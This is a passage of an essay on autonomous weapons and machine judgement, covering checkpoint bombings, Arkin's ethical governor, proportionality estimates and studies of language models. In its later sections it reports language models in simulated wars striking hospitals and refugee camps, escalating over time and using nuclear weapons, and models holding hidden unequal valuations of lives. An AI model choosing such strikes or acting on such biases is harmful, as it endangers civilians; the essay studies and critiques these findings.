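Some behaviour is harder to fake without weakening the attack. A bomber who stops 100 metres away, gets out and walks away from the truck has given up most of what he came to do, whether he is sincere or not. Hassan, a militiaman in Searcey's report, tells women who approach his checkpoint to drop whatever they are carrying. Those who obey make themselves less dangerous, and Hassan does not have to judge their feelings. But one woman ignored his shouts, raised her hand and set off her bomb.

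A person who obeys soldiers' orders can still be a danger to them if someone else holds the detonator. A handler could watch a coerced driver stop and surrender, wait for soldiers to come and help him, and then set off the bomb. The soldiers could still spare the driver, but they would have to keep their distance and he would have to get out of the truck by himself, which he could not do if his captors had tied him in.

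### Alternatives to killing

Recognising coercion helps the driver only if the soldiers can do something other than kill him. They might warn him, wait behind cover, disable the truck or capture him. Even some of the experts who wanted Melzer to leave restraint out of his guidance said the choice between capturing and killing matters greatly in practice, particularly in counter-insurgency operations with lower levels of violence.

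These options can go badly wrong. *Exploding Stereotypes* (2017), from the Combating Terrorism Center at the American military academy at West Point, points out that a Boko Haram bomber discovered by guards at a checkpoint may detonate there because the intended target is out of reach. In July 2015 people at a Nigerian mosque became uneasy about a 15-year-old girl and asked her to leave. Her bomb went off as she was leaving and killed 12 others. UN News' *Girls groomed for suicide missions fight back against the extremists* describes how the authorities in Bol, Chad, tried to arrest three girls later that year. Two set off their explosives. The third, Halima Yakoy Adam, whom the group had drugged, survived but lost both legs.

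Distance affects how many people a bomber kills. In May 2017 security staff intercepted three young men at the University of Maiduguri in Nigeria. One set off his bomb at once, and the other two retreated to a building site and detonated theirs. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, they killed only themselves.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could show more restraint here because they need not protect themselves. A soldier who is unsure about a truck may fire because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait for more information because its owners can accept losing it. At a checkpoint, it could let the truck come right up, order the driver out and give him time to obey.

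The extra time would help if the driver knows about the bomb and can warn people. The man at Cloghoge needed only enough time to jump out and shout. Extra time would not help with a carrier who believed she was delivering money, and it would give her handlers longer to choose when to detonate the bomb.

Arkin's argument also assumes that only the robot is at risk. If soldiers are sleeping behind it or people are shopping nearby, waiting endangers them just as it would if a soldier were waiting instead. And an army that can afford only a few such robots may program them to protect themselves, which would bring back a reason to fire early.

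Even where the argument succeeds, it supports keeping soldiers away from the truck more than letting a machine decide when to fire. A remotely controlled robot has no life to lose either, and its operator could question the driver through a loudspeaker and listen to his answer from the safety of a bunker. An autonomous robot would have a clear advantage only if the radio link failed or the operator reacted too slowly. If the link failed, the robot would have to decide by itself whether to believe a driver who said that someone was holding his son.

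## What contextual judgement is and whether a machine can have it

Deciding whether to believe the driver takes contextual judgement, which means working out what a general rule requires in a particular case, including which facts of the case matter. Critics of autonomous weapons often say that machines lack it. This claim is hard to assess because "contextual judgement" covers at least three abilities, and a machine could have one without the others.

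### Noticing, applying and yielding

Suppose the soldiers at the checkpoint have a written order to fire on any vehicle that passes the second warning sign without stopping.

A truck passes the sign with its hazard lights flashing and the driver leaning on the horn. It also has muddy doors and a football sticker on the windscreen. Nobody has told the soldiers which of these details matter, but most of them would pick out the lights and horn and realise that the driver may be warning them about his brakes.

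Next, two men come pushing a broken-down ambulance. An ambulance is a vehicle, but whoever wrote the order was thinking of cars that could reach the barrier in seconds. The soldiers have to apply the rule to a case that its author did not foresee.

Then a school bus loses its brakes on the hill. The order plainly covers it, but the soldiers can see that it is full of children. A sensible soldier jumps out of the way instead of shooting, because he knows when a rule should not be followed.

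This last ability is a little less demanding under international humanitarian law than elsewhere, because the law never obliges anyone to attack. A soldier who sets aside an order to fire does not breach IHL, but one who sets aside the ban on attacking civilians commits a serious violation. A designer could therefore let a machine make exceptions only to hold fire. The machine would still need some judgement about when to make them, because a turret that held fire whenever there was a conceivable reason to spare a vehicle would not stop any bombs.

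### Why a longer rulebook is not enough

One reason to doubt that more rules could supply these abilities goes back to Immanuel Kant. He defined judgement as "the capacity to subsume under rules", that is, to tell whether something falls under a given rule (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). He also held that there can be no rules for applying rules.

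Suppose the rule is to spare anyone who surrenders. A soldier has to know what counts as surrendering, so someone adds that raised hands count. Then a man raises only one hand because his other arm is broken. Someone adds a rule about broken arms, and then needs another about how to recognise a broken arm in poor light. Every new rule raises the same difficulty of knowing what counts, so at some point a person must see that the case fits without relying on another rule.

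This is as true of people as of machines, yet people still manage to apply rules. Kant's argument shows that the ability to apply rules cannot itself be another rule, but it doesn't show what that ability is or whether a machine could have it.

Computers end the regress differently, with instructions that need no interpretation. Schieman (2024) gives an example in *LAWS and the Law*: if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right. A rule like "treat people with respect" is at the other extreme, since it governs countless situations without describing any of them. The laws of war mostly fall in between. Schieman, who works at West Point, thinks people underrate how hard it is to follow such rules because they do it so easily themselves.

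The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a different limit, in language. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this uncertainty open texture. General words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, because rule-makers cannot foresee every case and have not decided how the rule should apply to those they miss. "Direct part in hostilities" has a wide uncertain edge, which is why Melzer's experts could not agree about voluntary human shields.

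Hart thought that when a rule does not settle a case, the judge has to choose, because there is no existing right answer to find. If he is right, a more accurate machine would not solve the problem. Somebody has to decide what the rule will mean from now on, and an army might reasonably not want a weapon's software to do that in the middle of a battle.

A more radical view is particularism, which holds that moral thought does not depend on having a suitable stock of principles. Its leading defender, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, bases it on a theory about reasons, according to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*. In this theory, a fact that is a reason for doing something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is often a reason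 to make the remark, and a stronger one if the mood is too gloomy, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive.

Similarly, how soldiers should respond to a driver's tears depends on the situation. If the soldiers can wait behind a wall, his tears are a reason to give him time. If there is a crowd at the barrier, his tears are also a reason to move the crowd back quickly, since they may mean he has been forced to carry a bomb.

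Dancy's opponents, called generalists, accept that reasons can vary like this but argue that they may vary in an orderly way. If only a limited number of conditions can strengthen or cancel a reason, someone could in principle write them all down. Dancy replies that any principles this produced would be "cosmic accidents".

Philosophers have not settled whether a complete list of moral conditions exists, but a weapons engineer may not need an answer. Nobody has written such a list, so the engineer could not program it into a system even if it exists. If none exists, a system might still respond correctly in almost every case it encounters, as people with good judgement presumably do.

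### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who argues that machines could show more restraint than soldiers, made the best-known attempt to build the laws of war into a weapon. He calls his design an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the governor mainly checks whether people have obliged the robot to engage the target and whether any active prohibition forbids it.

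In more detail, the governor works like this:

1. Perception software labels a possible target, for instance as a combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty. If this is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the weapon may not fire, though it can move to get a better view.
2. The governor converts the incoming data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
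3. It compares these statements with every active prohibition. If a single one applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.
4. It looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
5. If it finds one, it searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least incidental harm. It releases the attack only if that harm is acceptable for a target of the importance that people have assigned.

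The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for the mission. The governor stores the two separately because the rules of engagement change and the laws of war seldom do. Changing the stored laws requires two people's permission.

Arkin's team tried a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor receives four statements about the target: it is in the permitted area, the software has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark. The last triggers a prohibition, so the drone does not fire.

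Suppose instead that the mourners are a farmer's relatives, in a region where men bring their rifles to funerals. If the perception software labels them as soldiers with enough certainty, the governor receives the same four statements and again blocks the attack, but only because of where the family is standing. If they bury the farmer in a field outside the village, the prohibition on cultural landmarks no longer applies, and the drone can attack under an order to engage groups of enemy soldiers. The governor would have applied all its rules correctly to civilians mislabelled as soldiers.

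The mistake was in the label, before any rule was applied. Arkin lists accurate identification of targets as a major assumption of the work, and he built the governor to act on identifications supplied by something else. But identifying a person as a soldier takes most of the judgement. Adding a rule to spare anyone who surrenders would leave the same problem, because the rule could not apply until other software had classified a half-lowered rifle as a surrender.

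In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The philosopher Don Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, published in Dakota Digital Review, argues that a drone of Arkin's design would not have fired on it, because its rules would normally include the coordinates of hospitals. But the US military's inquiry found that the crew had taken off without their list of protected sites. A drone missing the same data would have had to recognise the hospital some other way, such as by a marking on the roof. The machine still has one advantage, because engineers can build a drone that will not take off until someone has loaded the list.

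### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turn the doubts about rules into an argument against autonomous weapons in general. They argue that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify that judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles, and that nobody can do this. They conclude that no machine can exercise moral judgement.

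They wanted an objection that better sensors could not remove. They say that their objection, if correct, holds "in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

They rely partly on Dancy and partly on John McDowell for the premise that nobody can codify moral judgement. McDowell wrote that however subtle a code of conduct was, cases "would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. They add that one need not be a particularist to accept this premise. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, believed that nobody could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions.

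Purves and colleagues leave open what judgement consists of. It might require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together. They think no computer can have any of these, and cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use to make decisions. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, similarly concludes that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them.

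The other premise, that a machine needs a codified morality, gets much less defence. In his critique *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), the legal scholar John Danaher points out that programmers can give a machine rules for learning from cases and let it form its own moral generalisations. They might also one day copy the workings of a human brain, which would not require anyone to state its principles either. Purves and colleagues accept that their premises could be false, but insist that, if true, they hold for every future machine. Danaher replies that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to be disproved.

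The argument also seems to use "codify" in two senses, and neither makes both premises true. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them. If that counts as a code, then McDowell has not shown that moral judgement is uncodifiable, because he was writing about rules that a person could state and follow. If it does not count, then a machine can run without a moral code, and the first premise is false. Whether any trained network has moral judgement remains open, and someone would have to examine networks to find out.

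Purves and colleagues distinguish mistakes about the facts, mistakes about what morality requires given the facts, and mistakes in carrying out a sound decision, such as firing too late. They concede to defenders of these weapons that machines might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. He reports that critics would choose the machine. Purves and colleagues answer that anyone who kills in war must also act for the right reasons.

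Danaher's figures are invented, and they assume that poor moral judgement causes few wrong decisions compared with slowness and bad eyesight. This may be true of a tank battle in a desert, but it is much less likely in a town where the gunmen wear ordinary clothes and some of the people carrying weapons are defending their homes.

### Learning judgement from examples

Howard agrees that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, and sees this as the main reason to go beyond Arkin's design. He and others are working on what he calls moral learners. These are neural networks that would learn habits of moral response from experience, much as children do, and would supplement the governor's fixed rules.

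Kant called examples "the go-cart of the judgement", in J. M. D. Meiklejohn's translation as quoted by Kwize. A go-cart was then a wheeled frame that held up a toddler learning to walk. Kant thought that people with weak judgement needed examples, but that nothing could cure a real lack of judgement, which he called stupidity. Schieman quotes a colleague's joke that machines "aren't even stupid".

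Grammar gives Howard's side some support. Fluent speakers can usually tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and generalists use this to argue that a skill can feel like perception and still follow rules. Language models now write grammatical sentences although nobody programmed them with the rules of grammar, so training can produce a skill that programmers could not have written out. But a language model learns from an enormous number of mostly grammatical sentences, whereas armies have few confirmed records of coerced drivers and nobody can produce more on demand.

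Arkin himself objects to moral learners. If a weapon's competence is hidden in a neural network, the weapon cannot give its reasons and its operator cannot reliably predict what it will do. Howard replies that people are also somewhat unpredictable and, when pressed for reasons, mostly rationalise after the event. He asks why we should demand more of robots.

One answer is that a soldier's odd habit affects the people he meets, while the same fault in a weapon's software affects everyone who encounters any copy of it. But engineers can run a program through thousands of variations on a single scene and record every response, which nobody could do with a soldier, so a machine's behaviour is easier to test even if its reasons may be harder to ask for. Howard would make states test weapons in realistic scenarios before using them, with requirements that suit the task. The British Brimstone missile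 only has to distinguish vehicles such as tanks from passenger cars inside a set area, while an automated sentry at a checkpoint would need to make much finer distinctions.

Such a sentry would have difficulty with unfamiliar cases. A network trained on cars and trucks may respond unpredictably to an ambulance with two men pushing it. People have this problem too, and some philosophers sympathetic to particularism accept that moral skill can fail in entirely new circumstances. But a soldier who has never seen anyone push an ambulance knows what ambulances are for and why people push things. He is also likely to realise that he is confused, which gives him a reason to wait, whereas a network might label the scene "vehicle approaching" with as high a confidence score as usual.

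A network can also give correct answers for irrelevant reasons. Suppose engineers train one on films of real surrenders. Soldiers tend to film a surrender once it is safe to stand up, so most of the films show the cameraman's comrades standing in the open. The network might learn to detect those standing men rather than the surrender itself. It would do well on more films from the same source, but fail when a man surrendered to a drone in an empty street.

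Ordinary accuracy scores will not reveal this. A better test would add two altered copies of every scene. One would change something that should reverse the decision, such as a rifle being raised to the shoulder instead of lowered to the ground. The other would change something that should not matter, such as a green coat instead of a brown one. A program would pass a scene only by getting all three versions right. A program that never fired would score zero, even if holding fire was right in most of the original scenes. One that tossed a coin would pass about one scene in eight.

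### What tests of language models have found

Language models are the easiest machine-learning systems to question about right and wrong because they answer in words. In 2025 the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues compared ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by a professional philosopher. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

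People rated the advice as good, but their ratings do not show how the model arrived at it or whether the model would have given different advice if one important fact had been different.

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues examined the reasoning more closely with MoReBench, a test also from 2025. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for what a good response should include or avoid. Some of the criteria concern whether the model identifies the relevant considerations, which is close to noticing which facts matter. A model's results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict its results on MoReBench, so an army should not assume that a model has good moral judgement because it is good at other difficult tasks.

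In work published in 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested how sensitive language models are to the wording of dilemmas. They first gave several models 22 dilemmas and compared the answers with those of 285 people from a representative American sample. When a rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, varied the wording of the questions. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice. People did not have this bias. The models showed the bias again on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

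None of these dilemmas concerned targeting, but an officer who asked a machine with such a bias whether to fire on the truck would get the answer "no". If he asked whether to hold fire, he might also get "no", even though the facts about the truck were the same.

Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and developers might be able to train them away. The studies also used older models, and current ones may do better. But a paired test should measure whether a model responds to relevant facts as well as whether its answers stay consistent when the question is reworded. A model could give the same answer however the officer phrased his question and still miss that the driver had got out and put his hands up.

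Advice columns also differ from checkpoints in that someone who writes to The Ethicist has already decided which facts matter and put them into clear sentences. She normally wants good advice, so she has little reason to mislead, and she can wait a week for a reply. A weapon would have to pick out the relevant facts from a camera image within seconds, while an armed group tried to make a bomber look like a farmer. A model's high marks for advice are almost no evidence of whether it could do this. They are somewhat more relevant when a staff officer has several hours to review a written account of a planned attack and can use the model to point out what he has missed.

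### What developers have said

In February 2026 the American Defense Department was pressing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to allow any lawful military use of them. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, publicly refused to lift two restrictions, one of them on fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that today's most advanced systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that without proper oversight the weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day.

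Amodei did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. He said they might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable. His view is closer to Danaher's than to that of Purves and colleagues, because he treats the lack of judgement as a fault that research might correct. He was defending his company's position in a contract dispute, and his statement included no test results.

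OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department a few days later and said its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. The contract wording it published is narrower. It bars the technology from independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control, so the ban depends partly on a policy the department can change.

Both companies were talking about large general-purpose models, which run in data centres. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia used a cheap minicomputer. Its makers did not need a model that could discuss ethics, and a large developer's refusal to supply one would not have stopped them.

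## Weighing lives against military advantage and against each other

A drone that finds the right man may still kill the people next to him. International humanitarian law allows this within limits, so somebody has to decide before the attack whether the expected deaths would be too many.

### Two sides with no common unit

The proportionality rule compares the civilian harm an attacker expects with the military advantage he anticipates. Whether an attack is lawful under this rule depends on those forecasts, even if the attack kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen or, by luck, kills nobody.

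Military advantage is harder to measure than deaths, which can be counted, and there is no rate for converting one into the other. An attack might stop the enemy from using a bridge for a week, or remove a commander whose deputy takes over within the hour. The size of the advantage also depends on the rest of the war, since the same bridge matters far more just before an offensive than after a ceasefire.

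An army could try to express the military advantage of an attack as the number of its own soldiers it expects to save. The advantage and the harm to civilians would then both be measured in lives, but somebody would still have to decide how many civilians the army may kill to save one soldier.

Some comparisons are still easy. Destroying a full hospital to kill one lookout is plainly excessive. If two bombs would do equal damage to a headquarters but one would kill three fewer civilians, choosing between them doesn't require weighing lives against military advantage. Software is well suited to this second kind of comparison, which belongs to the duty of precautions, because only the harm varies. Arkin's ethical governor would search for the least harmful option in this way, but people have to specify how important the target is.

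### Estimates and approval limits

Armed forces apply the rule by estimating the harm first and then deciding who may accept it. In the American method, staff draw a circle around the aim point, sized to the weapon's effects, and look for civilian buildings inside it. If they find any, they try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or a different angle of attack. If a building is still inside the circle, they estimate how many people are in it, based on its floor area, its use and the time of day, and then how many of them would die.

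In an invented example, a block of flats has 400 square metres of floor space and two people per 100 square metres at night, so it holds eight people. If staff expect half of them to die, the estimate is four deaths. The method leaves out passers-by nobody knows about, and assumes the bomb works properly and lands where it should.

Officers then compare the estimate with a non-combatant casualty value. If the estimate is higher, they must send the request to someone more senior. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, gives two past American values, taken from the legal scholar Gregory McNeal's study of leaked documents and testimony. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the value was 30, and requests above it went to the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008, strikes in towns reportedly had a value of 35, with requests above it going to officials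 as senior as the Secretary.

Such a value determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. An attack on one lookout that is expected to kill ten civilians would almost certainly be unlawful, even though ten is far below either limit. An attack expected to kill forty might be lawful if it would stop a major offensive.

A limit on approval can easily become an allowance. The intelligence officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said that early in the Gaza war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The Israeli military denied this and said it assesses every strike individually. If the officers are right, somebody judged proportionality once for each rank, and the staff handling a particular strike only had to check that the estimated civilian deaths were within the limit.

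Limiting the deaths allowed per strike also doesn't cap the total for a campaign. Lavender's list had 37,000 names at its peak, and an allowance of 15 deaths for each would allow 555,000 deaths, about a quarter of Gaza's population. No one is known to have proposed this, but a program that only checked each strike against the allowance would not have flagged the total.

### Two guards at the gate

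Suppose officers want to bomb a commander in his house. They expect the bomb to kill four civilians next door and two guards at the gate, whom the commander's group has forced to serve. A major may approve strikes with up to five expected deaths.

He has to make a moral judgement about whether the guards count. If he counts only the civilians, the total is four and he can approve the strike himself, but including the guards raises it to six and he has to send the request to a general.

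On Melzer's reading, the law will usually leave the guards out of this weighing even though they serve under threat, but morally they may keep at least part of their claim not to be killed.

The major might therefore want to give each guard a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The total is then 4 + 2*w*, which is within his limit if *w* is at most 0.5. He could not determine from the data whether *w* should be 0.4 or 0.6, but the choice determines whether the strike goes to the general.

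Software can hide this choice. If the approval screen has one box, labelled "civilians", it will show the number four. The screen's designer will have made the choice for the major, who may never learn that there was one. A better screen would list four civilians and two guards, and note any evidence that the guards are there against their will.

The general's approval would not make the strike lawful either. If the commander drives alone to another town every Thursday and the attackers can safely wait until then, they probably should, however they count the guards.

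### Counting people by their phones

The estimate of four assumed that staff knew roughly who was in the building. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how the Israeli military reportedly estimated this in Gaza. The military divided the territory into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate the share of residents who had stayed. Officers then assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. If half the sector's residents seemed to have left, a house that used to hold ten people would count as holding five.

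The method depends on phones having power and a signal, and Gaza often had neither. Young children and some elderly people do not carry phones. People also gather in wartime, which matters most when the estimate is for a single house.

Suppose two houses each held ten people before the war, and one family has since fled to the other's house, leaving one house empty and twenty people in the other. If phone data correctly show that nobody has left the area, the estimate is still ten for each house. The total is right, but an officer with a limit of ten could approve a strike on either house, and a strike on the occupied one would kill up to twenty people.

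Just Security compares the method with the way Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate Germany's tank production. They estimated 246 tanks a month, close to the true figure of 245, while spies had estimated 1,400. The Allies wanted a national total, though, while an officer choosing a bomb needs to know about a particular house on a particular night.

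The article argues that relying on such estimates breaches the duty to take feasible precautions, because Israel had drones over Gaza around the clock and could usually have looked at a building before bombing it. It suggests the military might reply that better intelligence was not feasible early in the war, and that a rough estimate was better than none. This reply is reasonable only when a strike is urgent.

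On this account, the military also learned little from its mistakes, because it rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed. Without those counts, nobody could tell whether the estimates were too low. A computer could correct its estimates quickly if people gave it the results of past strikes, which would be an advantage over an officer working from memory.

### How far experts agree

Even a perfect estimate does not settle how many deaths are too many. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), an article in the European Journal of International Law, tested whether experts would give similar answers. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), an earlier Hebrew report by three of the researchers, gives the details.

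The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read about two planned attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The researchers told them that the same advantage could not be gained in a less deadly way, so that they would think only about proportionality.

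Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, almost regardless of how many it killed, or up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to fill in. They could also decline to judge. Some received another version, which asked about an attack that would kill 30 civilians.

The table gives the answers of those who named a number. The range in brackets covers the middle half of the answers.

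| Group | Deaths allowed for the headquarters: median (middle half) | Deaths allowed for the air base: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

The experts understood the rule. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did. In comparisons of each person's two answers, academics and officers on average allowed more deaths for the more important target. But they disagreed widely about how many civilian deaths to allow. If an attack on the headquarters would kill 200 civilians, at least half of these academics would forbid it and at least a quarter would permit it.

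Lawyers' judgments did not differ much from philosophers', and combat experience made little difference among officers. Nationality mattered more. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an English summary of the work.

These figures come from fairly few people, since only 66 academics and 99 officers named a number for the headquarters. Participants may also have pictured different headquarters. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the rule as needing a coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths:

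permitted deaths = *k* × military value

He says nobody can state what *k* should be, and that the researchers had hoped experts would help. But two officers who agreed about *k* would still give different answers if one thought the headquarters was running the whole war and the other thought a reserve could replace it by morning. Commanders with a full intelligence file might agree more closely than people reading a short description.

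The result means that developers have no agreed set of correct answers for training or testing a machine. They could use the answers of one army's officers, but a program trained on the American officers' answers would presumably accept more civilian deaths than one trained on the Israeli officers' answers. Choosing the training data is therefore a policy decision.

Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, concludes that proportionality should be judged less by the number and more by what an army does before an attack and how it investigates afterwards. The article *In Bello Proportionality* goes further, arguing that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. It suggests approaching the rule through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character, and asking how a decent and prudent commander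 would decide. Software can help with Cohen's proposal by recording what staff checked and when, but it is less obvious how it could help with the virtue ethics approach.

### Language models choosing targets

Drinkall tested what language models do when they can choose targets themselves. He ran 90 simulated wars, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each run, six copies of one model played six invented countries for 14 turns, after one country had attacked another by surprise. Each turn, a copy could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 30. The list ranged from peace talks to air strikes and included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

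At least one country struck a civilian target in 66.7% of the runs with LLaMA, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 16.7% of those with Gemini. LLaMA made 3.47 such strikes per run on average, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. These results differed little between wars set in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea.

Each run behind these percentages involved up to 252 choices, with six countries taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns, and one civilian strike was enough to put a run in the worse category. But the descriptions of the civilian strikes were explicit. The strike on refugee camps was described as causing extensive civilian harm, and a planner who picked it even once would be in serious trouble.

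Drinkall also measured how much harm the models tolerated. For each type of civilian or dual-use target, he took the three deadliest suitable events from a database of recent conflicts and averaged the civilian deaths. The average was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. By this measure, the average harm per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

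The scores are rough. The figure for hospitals depends heavily on a single event with 471 recorded deaths, while the other two events average 80. The paper gives refugee camps a score of 86 in its main text and 64 in an appendix. Drinkall says the scores are useful only for comparing models with each other.

A more basic problem is that the models were not weighing these deaths against anything. The descriptions they chose from gave no casualty figures, so the rising average shows that they chose worse kinds of target in later turns. Civilian strikes rose from 2.5% of early turns to 25.3% of late ones, which probably explains much of the increase. Proportionality matters most when civilians are near a military target, but strikes on military targets received no score, so a strike on the commander with the two guards would not have appeared in the results.

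The experiment also had no human baseline, so it cannot show whether officers playing the same game would have done better. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression. His finding that the models got worse as a crisis went on is still useful, because a test of single decisions would not detect it.

Developers have since replaced all three models. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every simulation. He was studying escalation, so his results do not show how many civilian deaths a current model would accept in an attack on a headquarters.

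### Whose life comes first

Protecting soldiers sometimes leads to civilian deaths. An army can send infantry into a building to capture a gunman, which endangers the infantry, or bomb the building, which endangers the neighbours. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, say that international law gives no clear answer on how much a state may endanger civilians to protect its soldiers.

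Much of the debate concerns an ethics code by two Israelis, the philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin. They ranked whom a state should protect when it fights terrorism. Its own civilians come first, then other civilians in territory it controls, then its own soldiers, then civilians in territory it does not control. Michael Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit objected that soldiers should take as much care around the other side's civilians as they would around their own.

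Kasher and Yadlin's four-level ranking would be easy to program into a weapon, because it requires little more information than who someone is and who controls the ground they are standing on. Being easy to program does not count in its favour, because Walzer and Margalit object to the order of the levels. Their standard would be harder to program, since it depends on how much risk the army accepts for its own citizens, which the army might never have written down.

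### Automated triage

Medics also choose between lives, but without weighing them against military advantage. Suppose a surgeon can operate on only one of two wounded soldiers. The first has a 60% chance of surviving without surgery and a 90% chance with it. The second has a 5% chance without surgery and a 50% chance with it. The first is more likely to survive if operated on, but surgery raises the second's chance of survival more, by 45 percentage points compared with 30. A surgeon who wants the most survivors should therefore operate on the second. A computer that predicted these chances well would greatly help surgeons make such choices.

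Cases are harder when experienced medics disagree about priorities. In 2022 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to study whether people would trust algorithms with such decisions, using battlefield triage as the test. Since there was no agreed right answer to score an algorithm against, its researchers set out to measure the attributes that guide trusted human decision-makers, and then to build algorithms that matched a chosen person or profile.

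Brian Hu and colleagues (2024) worked on this approach in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, writing 62 triage scenarios that covered six attributes, including fairness and moral desert (giving weight to what a patient deserves). They then used instructions to steer several open language models towards a high or low level of each attribute. A model scored well if it chose as someone with that level of the attribute would.

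This is an honest way to handle disagreement, because somebody has to choose the values openly. But a model can match its profile perfectly when the profile is wrong. Suppose the father's bomb has gone off at the checkpoint, leaving him with a severed artery and a soldier beside him with a broken leg. A medic who gives great weight to what people deserve might treat the soldier first, and an algorithm matched to that medic would recommend the same. Additional Protocol I forbids this, because it protects wounded civilians as well as wounded soldiers and allows only medical reasons for treating one before another, so the medic must treat the father first.

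The law has already fixed how much desert counts in triage, so an army that used such a system would have to lock that setting, but nobody has fixed the value of *k* for targeting.

### How language models trade lives

Researchers have also looked for preferences that nobody deliberately gave a model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, some involving different numbers of people from different countries. They fitted a scale of value to the answers and calculated the implied exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

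No developer had asked for this, and it would be alarming in a program that ranked plans for air strikes. But the model may not have a stable view about Americans and Japanese. The researchers made it pick one outcome from each pair, so it could not answer that the lives count equally, and a slight leaning could look like a large difference in value. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences language models express can change a good deal with the format of the question.

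An army would need to test a model on the exact task the model would perform. It could give the model the same plan twice, changing only the nationality of the civilians nearby, and check whether the recommendation changed. A model whose preferences vary with the format could pass this test with one wording and fail it with another, so the army would have to repeat the test with many wordings.

### Agreement with people

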